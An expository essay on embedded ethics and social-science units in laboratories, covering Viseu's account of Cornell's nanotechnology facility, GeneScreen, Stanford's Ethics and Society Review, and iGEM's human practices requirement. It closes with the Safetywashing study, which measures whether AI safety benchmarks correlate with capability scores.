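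## First-person accounts by scholars working inside laboratories

Paul Rabinow led one of SynBERC's main lines of research, had the security of a professorship, and could air his complaint in a national newspaper. But many scholars who take posts inside laboratories are junior researchers on short contracts, and outsiders learn about their daily work only if they write about it. Their accounts are good evidence for things that no annual report records, such as how people in a meeting reacted to a suggestion, but weaker evidence for why other people acted as they did.

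### Three years at Cornell

In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) describes her time as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility from 2004 to 2007. She drew on documents, her memory and notes she took at the time.

In 2003 the NSF invited bids to run a national network of nanotechnology facilities. It asked applicants to list the social and ethical issues that would concern them and to plan for cooperation with social scientists. Cornell led the winning bid, which covered 12 sites and promised to embed several social scientists among them. In the spring of 2004 Viseu, who was finishing her doctorate, interviewed for one of the social science posts.

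The first half of the job interview went well. She talked about ethnography, the close observation of a group's daily life, with Bruce Lewenstein and Stephen Hilgartner. Lewenstein was a Cornell professor on the bid's team, and Hilgartner had sat on the committee that evaluated the genome project's working group in 1996. Then she met the laboratory manager and the facility's director, who asked whether nanotechnology was still too young to study its social and ethical implications, and then asked her to name some. She replied that nobody could name any without more research. She left certain she had failed, but she got the job and moved to Cornell in December.

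Her answer was standard in her discipline, but a director about to pay for a study of implications can reasonably ask for an example. Viseu writes that her refusal to supply a list remained a sore point for the next three years.

At her first weekly staff meeting, Viseu counted 25 people, six of them women. Halfway through, the manager told the administrative staff they could go, and four of the women left. Her colleagues introduced her as the "ethics coordinator". She explained that she was a social scientist who wanted to study how the facility worked, and that she had no plans to judge nanotechnology or anyone's performance. Nobody had any questions. The job title mattered because the staff expected an ethicist to talk about the consequences of their work outside the facility, while Viseu wanted to study what they did inside it.

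The staff were polite but distant, so she took the compulsory safety course and asked a colleague to teach her to make nanoscale devices. They spent three nights in the cleanroom, a laboratory kept almost free of dust. He drew the atomic structure of the table they were leaning on to explain the electron microscope, and she gave him a reading list from her own field. The next day, people who had only nodded at her before told her she had done well. That evening her teacher said that the director was excited too, and would list her training as an outreach activity in the facility's yearly review report. The work had earned her some technical standing among the staff, but the report would present her to the funder as a sympathetic member of the public whom the facility had educated.

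Viseu and Lewenstein also supervised a student making a video about the social and ethical issues of the facility's work, for a national programme of 81 undergraduates. They sent all the students two texts. In one, Lewenstein argued that researchers should find out which social issues matter instead of starting from a list. The other was about a fictitious intern who learns that laboratory science also involves politics and diplomacy. The next day the director came to Viseu's cubicle for the first time and told her that he "did not like the texts" and that the students would not like them either. He compared them to lessons that taught the language of mathematics instead of teaching that two plus two equals four. He also said he hoped for good survey results, though nobody had planned a survey. Viseu mumbled that she was sorry he felt that way, and ran to phone Lewenstein.

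She acknowledges that he may simply have preferred practical examples to theory. But she could not treat the conversation as one between equals, because he ran the facility that paid her.

Her other attempts to contribute had mixed results. When the staff planned training videos to prevent accidents in the cleanroom, she suggested asking users which machines gave them trouble. The room went silent, and the manager eventually said they could perhaps talk to "accommodating" users, which left out the people most likely to have an accident. Her safety proposal would have required little, and it is the clearest case in her account of a decision she tried to change. In 2005 she gave a talk based on what she had seen at the facility, including arguments over what counted as contamination. It seemed to go well, but at the next staff meeting the director told everyone that she was writing things down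 and that they should be careful what they said.

Managers did insist on one project, an online database of publications on the social and ethical issues of nanotechnology. Viseu objected that other groups already did this better. She built it anyway, and reports for the NSF's yearly evaluations always presented it as her main work. Her one small victory was the website's introduction, which explained that nobody could list the issues in advance. It stayed online for years after she left.

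The facility's director told Viseu that 95 percent of the budget was spent on infrastructure and running it, and that ethics was a small fraction. "That's why there's only one of you and not 5 of you," he said. He also mentioned her second supervisor, who started in 2006, so this may not have been the same director who disliked the readings. If so, the low priority of ethics didn't depend on one man. Viseu also cites David Guston's estimate that 0.5 to 1 percent of the national nanotechnology budget went to work on the field's social dimensions.

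### Are such posts designed to fail?

Viseu concludes that posts like hers are "designed to fail". She begins with a 2001 report for the NSF, in which Roco and Bainbridge wanted social scientists who would respect the professional integrity of nanotechnologists, communicate with the public and reduce the chance of "debilitating public controversies". Facilities, she argues, then hire one or two people without tenure, pay them, and judge them by products that a funder can count. An observation that is ordinary in the newcomer's own discipline looks like disloyalty there, so she either keeps quiet or becomes isolated. Because she is the only one in the post, the failure seems to be her fault.

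Viseu considers such posts failures because they do not open science to new questions and methods. She seems to have done well by the facility's standards, since its managers asked her to stay another six months when she announced in 2007 that she was leaving for a tenure-track job in Canada. The post may have succeeded at what the facility designed it to do, which was not what she wanted to do.

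Part of this argument rests on policy documents and applies beyond Cornell. Historical work on genomics gives it some independent support. In *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'*, Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024) used interviews, official papers and news coverage to trace how embedding became a preferred arrangement at NIH. They argue that it grew out of efforts to confine the genome project's ethics programme to anticipating and addressing public concerns, and that it restricted scholars' choice of topics and methods.

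The rest of Viseu's argument depends on one person's experience in an unusual place. The Cornell facility exists mainly to give outside users access to its equipment, not to do its own research, so its staff made few decisions about the direction of research that she could influence. A different director might have enjoyed the readings, and a more obliging scholar might have offered a provisional list of issues at the interview without giving up much.

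The evidence that others shared Viseu's experience is informal. When she told her story at conferences, many others, mainly women, described similar experiences. Christopher Kelty, an anthropologist in Los Angeles, told her in 2012 that so many embedded social scientists had emailed him with their concerns that he had started a database of their names. Her case is therefore unlikely to be isolated. But people who are happy in such posts have little reason to write to Kelty, and Viseu gives neither the number of names nor the number of posts, so we can't tell whether failure is the norm or merely common.

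The Cornell network would allow a better check, because its bid promised social scientists at several sites with the same funder but different local managers. If most of them were received as Viseu was, the design of the posts is probably to blame, but if their experiences varied widely, individual managers matter more than she suggests.

She proposes that facilities host teams instead of individuals, that the host not control the team's money, and that the team set its own activities and answer to reviewers from its own field. She would also bring back something like the genome project's grants programme, which, despite its limits, paid for critical scholarship.

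### Roles and rules in British synthetic biology

Viseu was alone, and a group might have done better. Ten social scientists, most of them at British universities, wrote *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) after working alongside synthetic biologists for a combined total of at least 48 years. They wanted to move beyond the ELSI model, in which they thought scholars speculated about a technology's promises and had little to do with the research itself.

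One group of social scientists working inside laboratories found that other people had already decided what roles they would play. A *critic*, or "nay-sayer", supplied objections. A *foreteller* predicted harmful consequences, because funders and governments require projects to anticipate them. The group also worried about becoming "yes men". People in any of these roles can be busy and even popular without affecting an experiment. The foreteller's position is particularly weak, because nobody at the bench has to deal immediately with the future she describes.

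Scholars moved between criticizing a project from outside and working on it as colleagues. Working as colleagues was riskier for their careers, because collaboration took time and universities usually give less credit for interdisciplinary publications than for work within one discipline. The risk was greatest for junior researchers whose pay came from a grant led by a natural scientist. Unlike professors, who can decide when to be critics, junior researchers presumably have to take the role they are offered.

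The imbalance extended to reading, as scientists complained that the social scientists' writing was opaque but were content for their own papers to be inaccessible to outsiders. Balmer and colleagues remark that their position often required them to empathise with people in power, who rarely had to do the same.

Their five rules are meant as flexible advice from experience.

| Rule of thumb | What it means in practice |
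|---|---|
| Experiment together | Scientists as well as social scientists commit time and money to new ways of working before a funder awards the grant |
| Take risks | Social scientists try unfamiliar roles and forms of presentation, such as art and design, while funders and universities protect the people with most to lose |
| Reflect together | All partners regularly discuss how the collaboration is going and whose contributions get credit |
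| Discuss goals that the partners do not share | Partners say openly that they want different things, even if this sometimes ends the relationship |
| Be good neighbours | Partners respect their differences and deal with conflict, and nobody has to "get on board" with the project's aims |

Some other social scientists recommend hiding some of one's aims from collaborators. Balmer and colleagues respond that the concealment becomes unbearable in a long collaboration. They also advise refusing most last-minute invitations to join grant applications. This advice is sound, but a researcher whose contract ends soon may not be able to follow it, and they offer her little beyond asking funders and universities to protect her.

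*We have never been ELSI researchers*, a reply to the group's earlier manifesto, argues that the call for something new misreads two decades of ELSI work. It warns that relying on collaboration alone can hide questions of power, and recommends independent outside scrutiny too. The two sides differ partly in emphasis, since Balmer and colleagues accept a role for external criticism.

### A seat at the table in genomic screening

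The GeneScreen project at the University of North Carolina gave embedding a fairer chance than Viseu's post did. Its ELSI researchers were there from the initial design to the end, and they belonged to the groups that did the work. Conley, Prince and colleagues, in *Is Real-Time ELSI Realistic?*, recorded meetings as they took part in them and interviewed participants at the conclusion. (The lead author is John Conley, from the university's law school, and not the Shannon Conley of the STIR placements.)

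GeneScreen aimed to test 1,000 adults from the general population for gene variants that cause serious but treatable conditions, and to tell them the results. In *Which Results to Return*, Lázaro-Muñoz, Conley and colleagues studied the committee that chose the genes over seven one-hour meetings. A medical geneticist chaired it, and three of the five ELSI researchers who wrote the study were members. The committee scored each gene on five criteria, such as the severity of the disease and the effectiveness of treatment, for a maximum of 15 points. It considered only the 41 of 168 candidates that scored at least 11, and chose 17 of them.

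Some members argued for a strict threshold because GeneScreen would be approaching healthy people, unlike an earlier project that had already sequenced its patients' DNA for other reasons. This argument is as much ethical as medical. An ethicist's influence becomes harder to trace as she fits better into a committee, and here the study identifies the speaker only as a committee member, so readers can't tell whether a geneticist or an ELSI researcher made the argument.

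The ELSI researchers also noticed inconsistencies in the scoring. The committee usually scored the worst disease a gene could cause, but for the BRCA genes it scored breast cancer, although one member thought ovarian cancer was worse. A record of such judgements is useful to later committees even if it did not affect this one.

Conley and colleagues judge that they largely succeeded if success means taking full part in the project and getting a hearing. They could identify only a few examples of success if it means changing the direction of the project's genomic or public health work, or confirming after careful deliberation that the existing plan was right. This second standard is looser than influence as defined here, because the host would have followed a confirmed plan anyway, so the number of real changes must have been small. They write that they had a seat at the table but were mostly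 "tolerated guests".

They found no intention to exclude the scholars. They blame gaps in technical knowledge, scientists' assumptions about what counts as knowledge, and the pressures of time and money. This is a useful corrective to Viseu's story of a suspicious director, but it is discouraging. If willing hosts and well-placed scholars managed only a few changes, replacing unsympathetic directors would not solve the problem.

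A tight schedule can keep required ethics research from influencing a project. In the fourth phase of eMERGE, a genomics research network, the National Human Genome Research Institute reserved the first year for studies of ethical, legal and social implications, which were supposed to guide how the network recruited people and returned their results. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* reports that the sites, under pressure to start enrolling, had largely settled their procedures before the findings arrived.

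A more positive account comes from WISDOM, a trial that tailors breast cancer screening to each woman's estimated risk. Its embedded ethnographers observed hundreds of meetings of more than 20 working groups, according to *The role of polygenic risk scores in breast cancer risk perception*. *Moving toward Equity through Embedded ELSI Ethnography* (James, Riddle and colleagues, 2024) describes six years of this work. The investigators asked the ethnographers for advice on consent and on whether to use one method of assessing risk for only one racial group. The ethnographers found ethical problems in matters that the trial team regarded as logistics. They could also respond immediately when a meeting discussed how to include transgender participants in a trial about "women's health".

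WISDOM's investigators brought questions to the ethnographers, whereas Viseu's director did so only at her interview. But the WISDOM questions concerned the treatment of participants, where scientists already expect ethicists to be useful. *Ethical Responsibility Very Often Gets Drowned Out*, a 2021 interview study of ten genome scientists, found the same expectation. Several thought ELSI expertise was irrelevant to them because they worked with existing data and had no contact with patients. Only three had ever collaborated with an ELSI scholar, and none of the three mentioned having looked for one. The study recruited scientists who had published genetic research on intelligence and education, so they may differ from those who agree to host an ethicist. Even so, their answers suggest that scientists will be less willing to listen to embedded scholars in basic research than in a clinical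 trial.

### Pay, silence and technical skill

Scholars who depend on a host laboratory can feel pressure to stay silent even though the host rarely threatens them. Viseu writes that asserting her expertise distanced her from the people who paid her salary, and that staying silent became her most attractive option, though she was ashamed of it. She was also fond of her colleagues and wanted their good opinion, which had a similar effect. She cites Hackett and Rhoten, who found that after some years inside an organisation even a committed researcher tries to avoid any risk of harming it. They attribute this to the researcher's position as half insider and half outsider rather than to adopting the host's views.

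Career pressures can also lead a host group to ignore its safety unit or ethicist without anyone deciding to. One early-career geneticist in the interview study wanted to work with bioethicists, tried on his own and failed. He said the need to publish and win promotion left little motive to try, apart from a sense of ethical responsibility that "very often gets drowned out".

Criticism turns into public relations through ordinary steps. Funders want yearly reports of things that can be counted. Scholars can count new database entries, and they can list training sessions as outreach, but they can't easily count a good question asked at a staff meeting. Scientists' expectations add to the pressure, since the genome scientists in the interview study mostly saw ELSI scholars as communicators who help the public understand genomics. Dolan and colleagues report a stronger claim, that scholars who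 share funding with the science have no choice but to manufacture public acceptance of it. "No choice" is too strong, because some of the genome project's grantees did criticise the project, although they worked in universities rather than alongside the scientists.

Technical competence is the only source of influence a newcomer can build without anyone's permission. Viseu's three nights in the cleanroom did more for her standing than her introduction at the staff meeting, and Conley and colleagues listed gaps in knowledge among their main barriers. But competent newcomers may still be ignored. Viseu's colleagues admired how she handled herself in the cleanroom but had no use for her suggestion about the people who worked there.

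### Who writes and who stays silent

Viseu left Cornell in 2007 but waited until 2015 to publish, when she thought it was safe for her own career and for her former colleagues. She says most accounts of failure are never published. Scholars tell them at conferences "with some shame", and audiences respond enthusiastically.

The scholars who know most about working inside a laboratory may be the least able to write about it. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers*, based on a workshop in Oxford, found that junior scholars in the field often lack the support of a home discipline and have limited resources and funding. Publishing a critical article about a former employer would do little to fix either problem, and researchers who have left academia have no professional reason to write one.

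Most scholars who write these accounts are social scientists trained to look for power in everyday encounters. They notice things that a chemist in the same post would miss, and may sometimes see a slight in what the chemist would consider just a badly run meeting. Publishing an article about a failed collaboration is also a kind of academic success, as Viseu acknowledges about her own. Hosts seldom give their side. Viseu's director might have described an employee who would not name a single ethical issue, took notes on her colleagues and sent engineering students readings that he considered useless.

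### The four tests

None of these accounts describes a host giving up something it badly wanted. Viseu could not get the facility to consult its more troublesome users, and GeneScreen's researchers can identify at most a few changes. The unit had the least control over its own work at Cornell, where the host paid Viseu and made the database compulsory. The ELSI researchers at GeneScreen and WISDOM could design their own studies but had to fit them around a project that other people ran.

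All the groups published criticism. Viseu named her host, but the facility refused her a copy of its original grant proposal in her last month, and an NSF official later refused too.

There was little open disagreement. When the director objected to the readings, Viseu apologised, and she reports no further action by him. The managers later asked her to stay on, which could mean that they valued her work or that she had caused them very little trouble.

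## Evaluations of ethics requirements attached to grants and prizes

The Cornell facility could ignore its social scientist because nothing it wanted depended on her approval. A funder can change this by withholding money until researchers explain how their work might do harm and what they will do about it. The researchers then do part of a safety unit's job themselves, without anyone being embedded in their laboratory. Stanford University attaches such a requirement to some of its AI grants, and iGEM, the student competition that took up the term *human practices*, attaches one to its medals and prizes. The NSF's condition at SynBERC worked differently, because it led to a permanent unit.

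### Why human-subjects review leaves a gap

At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the risks to participants before researchers can collect data from people. But federal rules bar these boards from considering "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", a passage quoted on Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. If engineers test a face recognition system on volunteers, the board will ask whether the volunteers' photographs are secure, but not whether a government could use the finished system to track down dissidents. If the engineers use only existing photographs, the board may not review the project at all.

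In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) oppose some scholars' proposal to widen the remit of institutional review boards, because the boards are already overburdened and their members get too little training in the existing rules. They add that informed consent doesn't solve the problem either, because a study's results can harm a whole group, including members who refused to take part. They would rather make researchers responsible, with help from colleagues. Several of them run Stanford's alternative, so they are not neutral, but their point about consent still holds.

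### How Stanford's review works

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with applications for grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Each applicant adds a statement of about one page to the proposal. The instructions suggest three parts for each risk: a description of it, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and how the project's design applies that principle. Applicants have to imagine their work after a company has commercialised it or a government has turned it into policy. The organisers added the demand for remedies because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, according to *ESR*, a 2021 paper by Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, co-founded the review.

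HAI first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund, and sends only these to the ethics panel. Panel members come from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must reply.

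The first comments are anonymous, so that a professor can criticise a colleague's project without damaging their relationship. The panel's chairs then email or meet with the team for as many rounds as needed. HAI releases the money when the process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

One of the first proposals came from researchers in medicine and electrical engineering who wanted to measure stress at work without invasive equipment. In their statement, they acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. They promised to take privacy seriously but gave no principle or design feature that would protect anyone. The panel sent the statement back and asked for specific features.

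The researchers met one of the chairs and wrote a reply about how they would protect their data. The reply did not address the risk, since an employer who buys a finished sensor collects his own data. After a further request, they promised to explain the privacy features of their design, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this enough for the level of risk and recommended funding.

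The team probably would not have made this promise without the review, since it had twice failed to offer anything similar. But the researchers kept the same project, aim and grant, and the promise mainly affects their papers, where an employer can ignore a paragraph about privacy.

### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants most often discussed whether their data represented everyone affected, while panellists most often raised harms to particular groups.

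Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. The review had influenced the design of their project, according to 58 percent of respondents. All were willing to go through it again, though 37 percent of those whose proposals had passed straight through would do so only if required. Most also thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits the researchers even if the review doesn't improve safety.

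The percentages match a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported some influence. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent, which is wide because the sample is so small. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects that did not answer, it influenced at most 15 of the 35, or 43 percent. However, the survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had asked for more.

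The interviews were a harder test because interviewees were asked to name concrete changes. Only four of the 16 could. An engineer studying well-being in buildings said the team "might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". A second researcher changed how the project worked with local experts, and a third reconsidered privacy and possible misuse. Six more said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to have an effect. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel's comments concerned.

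The survey's 58 percent therefore seems to include many researchers who thought harder about their projects but did not change them. Four in 16 is still a fairly good result for a page of writing and some comments from colleagues.

### Promises and what researchers did later

The evaluation took place when many projects had barely started, so it mostly measured changes in plans. Even the engineer's answer was about what the team "might" do. The promises that Bernstein and colleagues describe would be fairly easy to check later.

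| Project | What the researchers promised | What would show that they did it |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutoring systems | To design for a teacher in the room, and to test whether the system works for diverse groups of students | The finished system relies on a teacher, and the papers report results by group |
| AI analysis of satellite and other remote images | To test the models worldwide, with special attention to Africa | The papers report accuracy by region |
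| Stress sensor | To explain the privacy features in every paper | Every paper contains the explanation |

The founders planned to ask for a short update on the ethics statement in each project's annual report. But in its *2026 Seed Grants* call, Stanford HAI asks winners for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, and does not list the ethics commitments. These grants last one year, so the final report is the obvious place to ask for an update. The European Research Council has stricter formal rules. For projects with complex ethical issues, it writes the researchers' commitments into the grant contract, according to Waeiss and colleagues. The funder can then enforce them, provided that somebody checks compliance.

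### Lessons after five years

In November 2024 the scholars who run the review sent the NSF a letter about their experience, which Stanford HAI (2024) published. By then they had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80 percent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent.

They had learned to judge a technology in the setting where people would use it. A tool for diagnosing cancer, for example, raises a new problem if insurers can use it to deny claims. They had also found that researchers without training in ethics need a template with specific questions. They advised the NSF to ask about possible harms in the part of an application where researchers already describe the benefits to society. They thought adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than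 setting up a separate process.

The letter contains the best evidence so far that a review affected what researchers did. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the template, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the panel for help, which led the ESR to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

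This is one case, and the people who run the review chose it. They also wrote that the process influences researchers' later projects, but they gave no measurements of this and no newer figure to compare with the 58 percent.

HAI still used the review in 2026, when it expected to award about 25 seed grants of up to $75,000 each. The panel's recommendation is one of HAI's selection criteria. There is less evidence of adoption elsewhere. Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring the review and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. In 2025, Waeiss and colleagues listed similar efforts at the European Research Council and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that asks authors to discuss the effects of their work, but did not name another university with its own version. One obstacle is that a large funder would need academics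 to read hundreds or thousands of proposals.

### Human practices in iGEM

In iGEM, student teams engineer an organism, usually a microbe, and present it to judges. Teams that meet set criteria receive bronze, silver or gold medals, and a few also win special prizes. Human practices became a gold medal criterion and the subject of a special prize in 2008. Teams could easily avoid the criterion at first, since the rules from 2010 let them earn gold by helping another team or improving an existing genetic part instead. The organisers added a human practices element to the silver medal in 2013, and by 2021 it was one of three pillars of that medal, alongside engineering success and collaboration, according to iGEM.

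*Left to their own devices* (Balmer and Bulpin, 2013) describes ten months in 2010 with the University of Sheffield's team, whose six students were engineering bacteria to detect cholera in water. Andrew Balmer, a sociologist, advised the students on human practices, and Kate Bulpin, a doctoral student, joined the team as an ethnographer. Balmer and Bulpin also interviewed 15 participants and advisers from seven other institutions. Almost all of the participants said their projects had raised no ethical problems and that they expected none.

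Balmer and Bulpin wanted the Sheffield students to examine how they worked as well as what they were making. Together they mapped the project with sticky notes and redrew the map as an electrical circuit, with advisers who had discouraged an idea as resistors and those who had helped one along as amplifiers. The exercise made the team's unofficial leader think about how much he was doing alone, and he brought two other students into the design of the DNA sequences. The drawings also showed that the biologists and engineers had drifted apart, but did not bring them back together.

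At the final event, a judge asked how the team's human practices work had changed the project or improved the product, and the students struggled to answer. They received a bronze medal. Imperial College London won the human practices prize by showing how discussions with sociologists had shaped the design of its imagined product.

The judge's question was a good one, and close to the first of the four tests used here, but it favours influence that improves the product. *Designing reflection at the iGEM Jamboree* (2015), by social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, reported that judges rewarded work with stakeholders that shaped the product more often than education or outreach. That year the organisers split the prize into one award for integrated design and another for education and public engagement. A team competing for the design award has a reason to find and report a change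 in its design, and the most attractive change is one that makes the product better. A team that dropped its idea for ethical reasons would have little to show the judges.

The integrated prize is still awarded. NYU Abu Dhabi (2025) won it in a competition of 421 teams and describes it as an award for involving stakeholders and communities in responsible science.

### Box-ticking

A common objection to ethics requirements is that applicants will write whatever gets them approved. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose reviewing projects afterwards as well. Similarly, according to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), authors' statements in conference papers about the effects of their work often emphasise the benefits,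 perhaps because they have reviewers in mind.

Participants in both programmes have complained that the requirements can become a formality. One Stanford engineer said the last round of questions felt like "busy work" because it was not going to change the research design. An iGEM judge, writing for the Genomics Forum (2011), found that many teams treated human practices as "a box to be ticked". A student told the Sheffield team that there was no point in worrying about gold until you had "ticked all the boxes to get silver", which at that time meant getting the biology to work.

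The organisers of iGEM reply that human practices is "not any specific activity or set of activities", so teams have no fixed checklist to complete. They ask teams to show how reflection changed the project's purpose, design and execution. They also call the programme an experiment and review it every year. But teams can still study what won before. UH iGEM's *Human Practices Strategy Guide* (2026), written by one team for its own members, offers a "step-by-step playbook" for the gold medal and the special prize, and begins with what past winners did. It also promises engagement that "actually changes the project", so a team that wants the prize may still do substantive work.

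Stanford's organisers say the panel is meant to coach researchers rather than review them. That may discourage box-ticking, because a conversation is probably harder to fake than a form. In one case, the panel asked an earth scientist how the project would share its findings on sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that sea level near an ice sheet was not more affected than elsewhere, and the panel accepted this and dropped the question, whereas a form would still have required an answer.

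But researchers also asked for more examples and more specific prompts, which make it easier to copy an answer. The Ethics and Society Review instructions now list common risks with sample remedies. One sample is a promise to use the "bully pulpit" of Stanford researchers to argue for privacy in papers and talks, which is almost exactly what the stress-sensor team offered after several exchanges. A later applicant can make the same promise in the first draft without thinking about it. Examples can also help applicants notice risks, as they did for the toxicity researchers, who recognized the danger of their algorithm by reading them.

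Box-ticking probably threatens the quality of the statement more than that of the review as a whole. Even a careless statement sends the project to two outside readers, who have usually noticed something the applicants left out. That protection would weaken if the panel received more proposals and had less time for each.

### What participants' answers can show

Researchers who have just been through a compulsory review can reliably say whether it was tolerable and which issues were new to them, but they are less reliable on whether it changed their project. Those at Stanford had received money from HAI and might want more. Interviewers from outside the panel and the grant programme promised them confidentiality, but also told them that a report would go to HAI's executive committee. Some had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, and nobody had measured their attitudes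 beforehand. The researchers had more reason to report an influence than to deny one, so the five who reported no change are more convincing than those who reported a vague influence.

Stanford could use documents it already holds to count how many promises researchers kept, by comparing the original proposals with the revised statements and then with the published papers. HAI could also run a small trial among proposals that cause little concern, sending the panel's comments to a random half of the teams and comparing the two groups' projects a year later.

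The Stanford review got researchers to do extra work and make new promises, but no first-year project lost its funding. HAI mainly controls the process. It chooses which proposals the panel sees, helps pay for the review and settles disagreements between the panel and the researchers. In iGEM, the organisers set the criteria and the judges apply them.

Both programmes have allowed published criticism. Bernstein and colleagues published their participants' complaints, and Balmer and Bulpin criticised the competition they had taken part in. But only people at Stanford can read its example statements, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the panel is. Open disagreement is hard to find. The panel supported every proposal in the first year, so HAI never had to choose between the panel's advice and a project it wanted to fund.

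## Measurements of whether AI safety work differs from capability work

Viseu's colleagues at Cornell had little use for her work. An alignment researcher in a machine learning group, by contrast, has the same training as her colleagues, uses the same code and publishes at the same conferences. Her results may also help her colleagues. Making a language model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer in one respect and also a better product.

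This allows a form of co-optation that hardly arose in nanotechnology or synthetic biology. The host only has to praise and promote the work it can use, while students join the projects that are going well. It doesn't have to ignore the unit or ask it for reassuring pages in a grant report. After five years the unit may have more staff and citations, yet work mostly on problems the host would have paid someone to solve anyway.

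This kind of drift should be detectable in published work. Researchers have looked for related patterns in the benchmarks that developers use to show progress in safety and in co-authorship records.

### The safetywashing study

An early proposal, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), was a questionnaire that asks researchers whether their project would also improve general abilities such as reasoning, planning or efficiency. The paper calls such side effects *capabilities externalities* and treats a yes as some, but not decisive, evidence that the project does not shift the balance towards safety. But researchers who want funding have an incentive to answer no.

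In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a calculation to address whether AI safety work differs from capability work. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They studied benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks used to score AI models. If more capable models automatically do better on a "safety" benchmark, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress in safety.

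The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across the models. This sum is a model's *capability score*, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.

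They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

Here is the calculation for five invented models and two invented safety tests. The second test measures how often a model resists jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting it to produce harmful answers. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

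| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness quiz, percent (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted, percent (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 (1) | 31 (1) | 70 (4) |
| B | −1.2 (2) | 45 (3) | 52 (2) |
| C | 0.1 (3) | 42 (2) | 81 (5) |
| D | 1.4 (4) | 58 (4) | 48 (1) |
| E | 2.7 (5) | 66 (5) | 64 (3) |

On the quiz, only B and C swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test, Σd² is 9 + 0 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26, so ρ is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer could expect a more capable model to do better on the quiz, but not on the jailbreak test.

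The real results varied just as widely. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with the capability score |
|---|---|
| Reading and science questions used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 and 0.78 |
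| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Social bias (three tests) | 0.33, 0.29 and −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capabilities. The choice of metric could affect the correlation as much as the topic did. Ren and colleagues used two standard measures on the same questions to test how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that isolates the error in the model's confidence correlated at 0.20.

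They concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models get larger, and leave the strongly correlated problems to capability researchers, since larger models would probably solve those anyway.

The study gives three explanations of how safetywashing arises. The first is that people treat work as safety research by default if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. The second is that companies report safety scores that correlate with capabilities to look responsible, particularly when regulators are watching. The third is that researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. The first matters most for embedded safety units, because whatever a unit publishes would be treated as safety research by default. All three explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, because it measured benchmarks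 rather than motives.

### Later tests and objections

The correlation depends on which models are tested as well as on the benchmark. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary of the study, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could by itself produce a correlation. In the invented example, if E's developer trains it to resist 90 percent of jailbreaks instead of 64, the correlation moves from −0.3 to +0.3, although the test is the same and the improvement in safety is real.

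One team member accepted that correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models, and called them "a good first step". According to the summary, the ideal is to have training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each new model is safer by default. A high correlation can therefore be a sign that earlier safety research succeeded.

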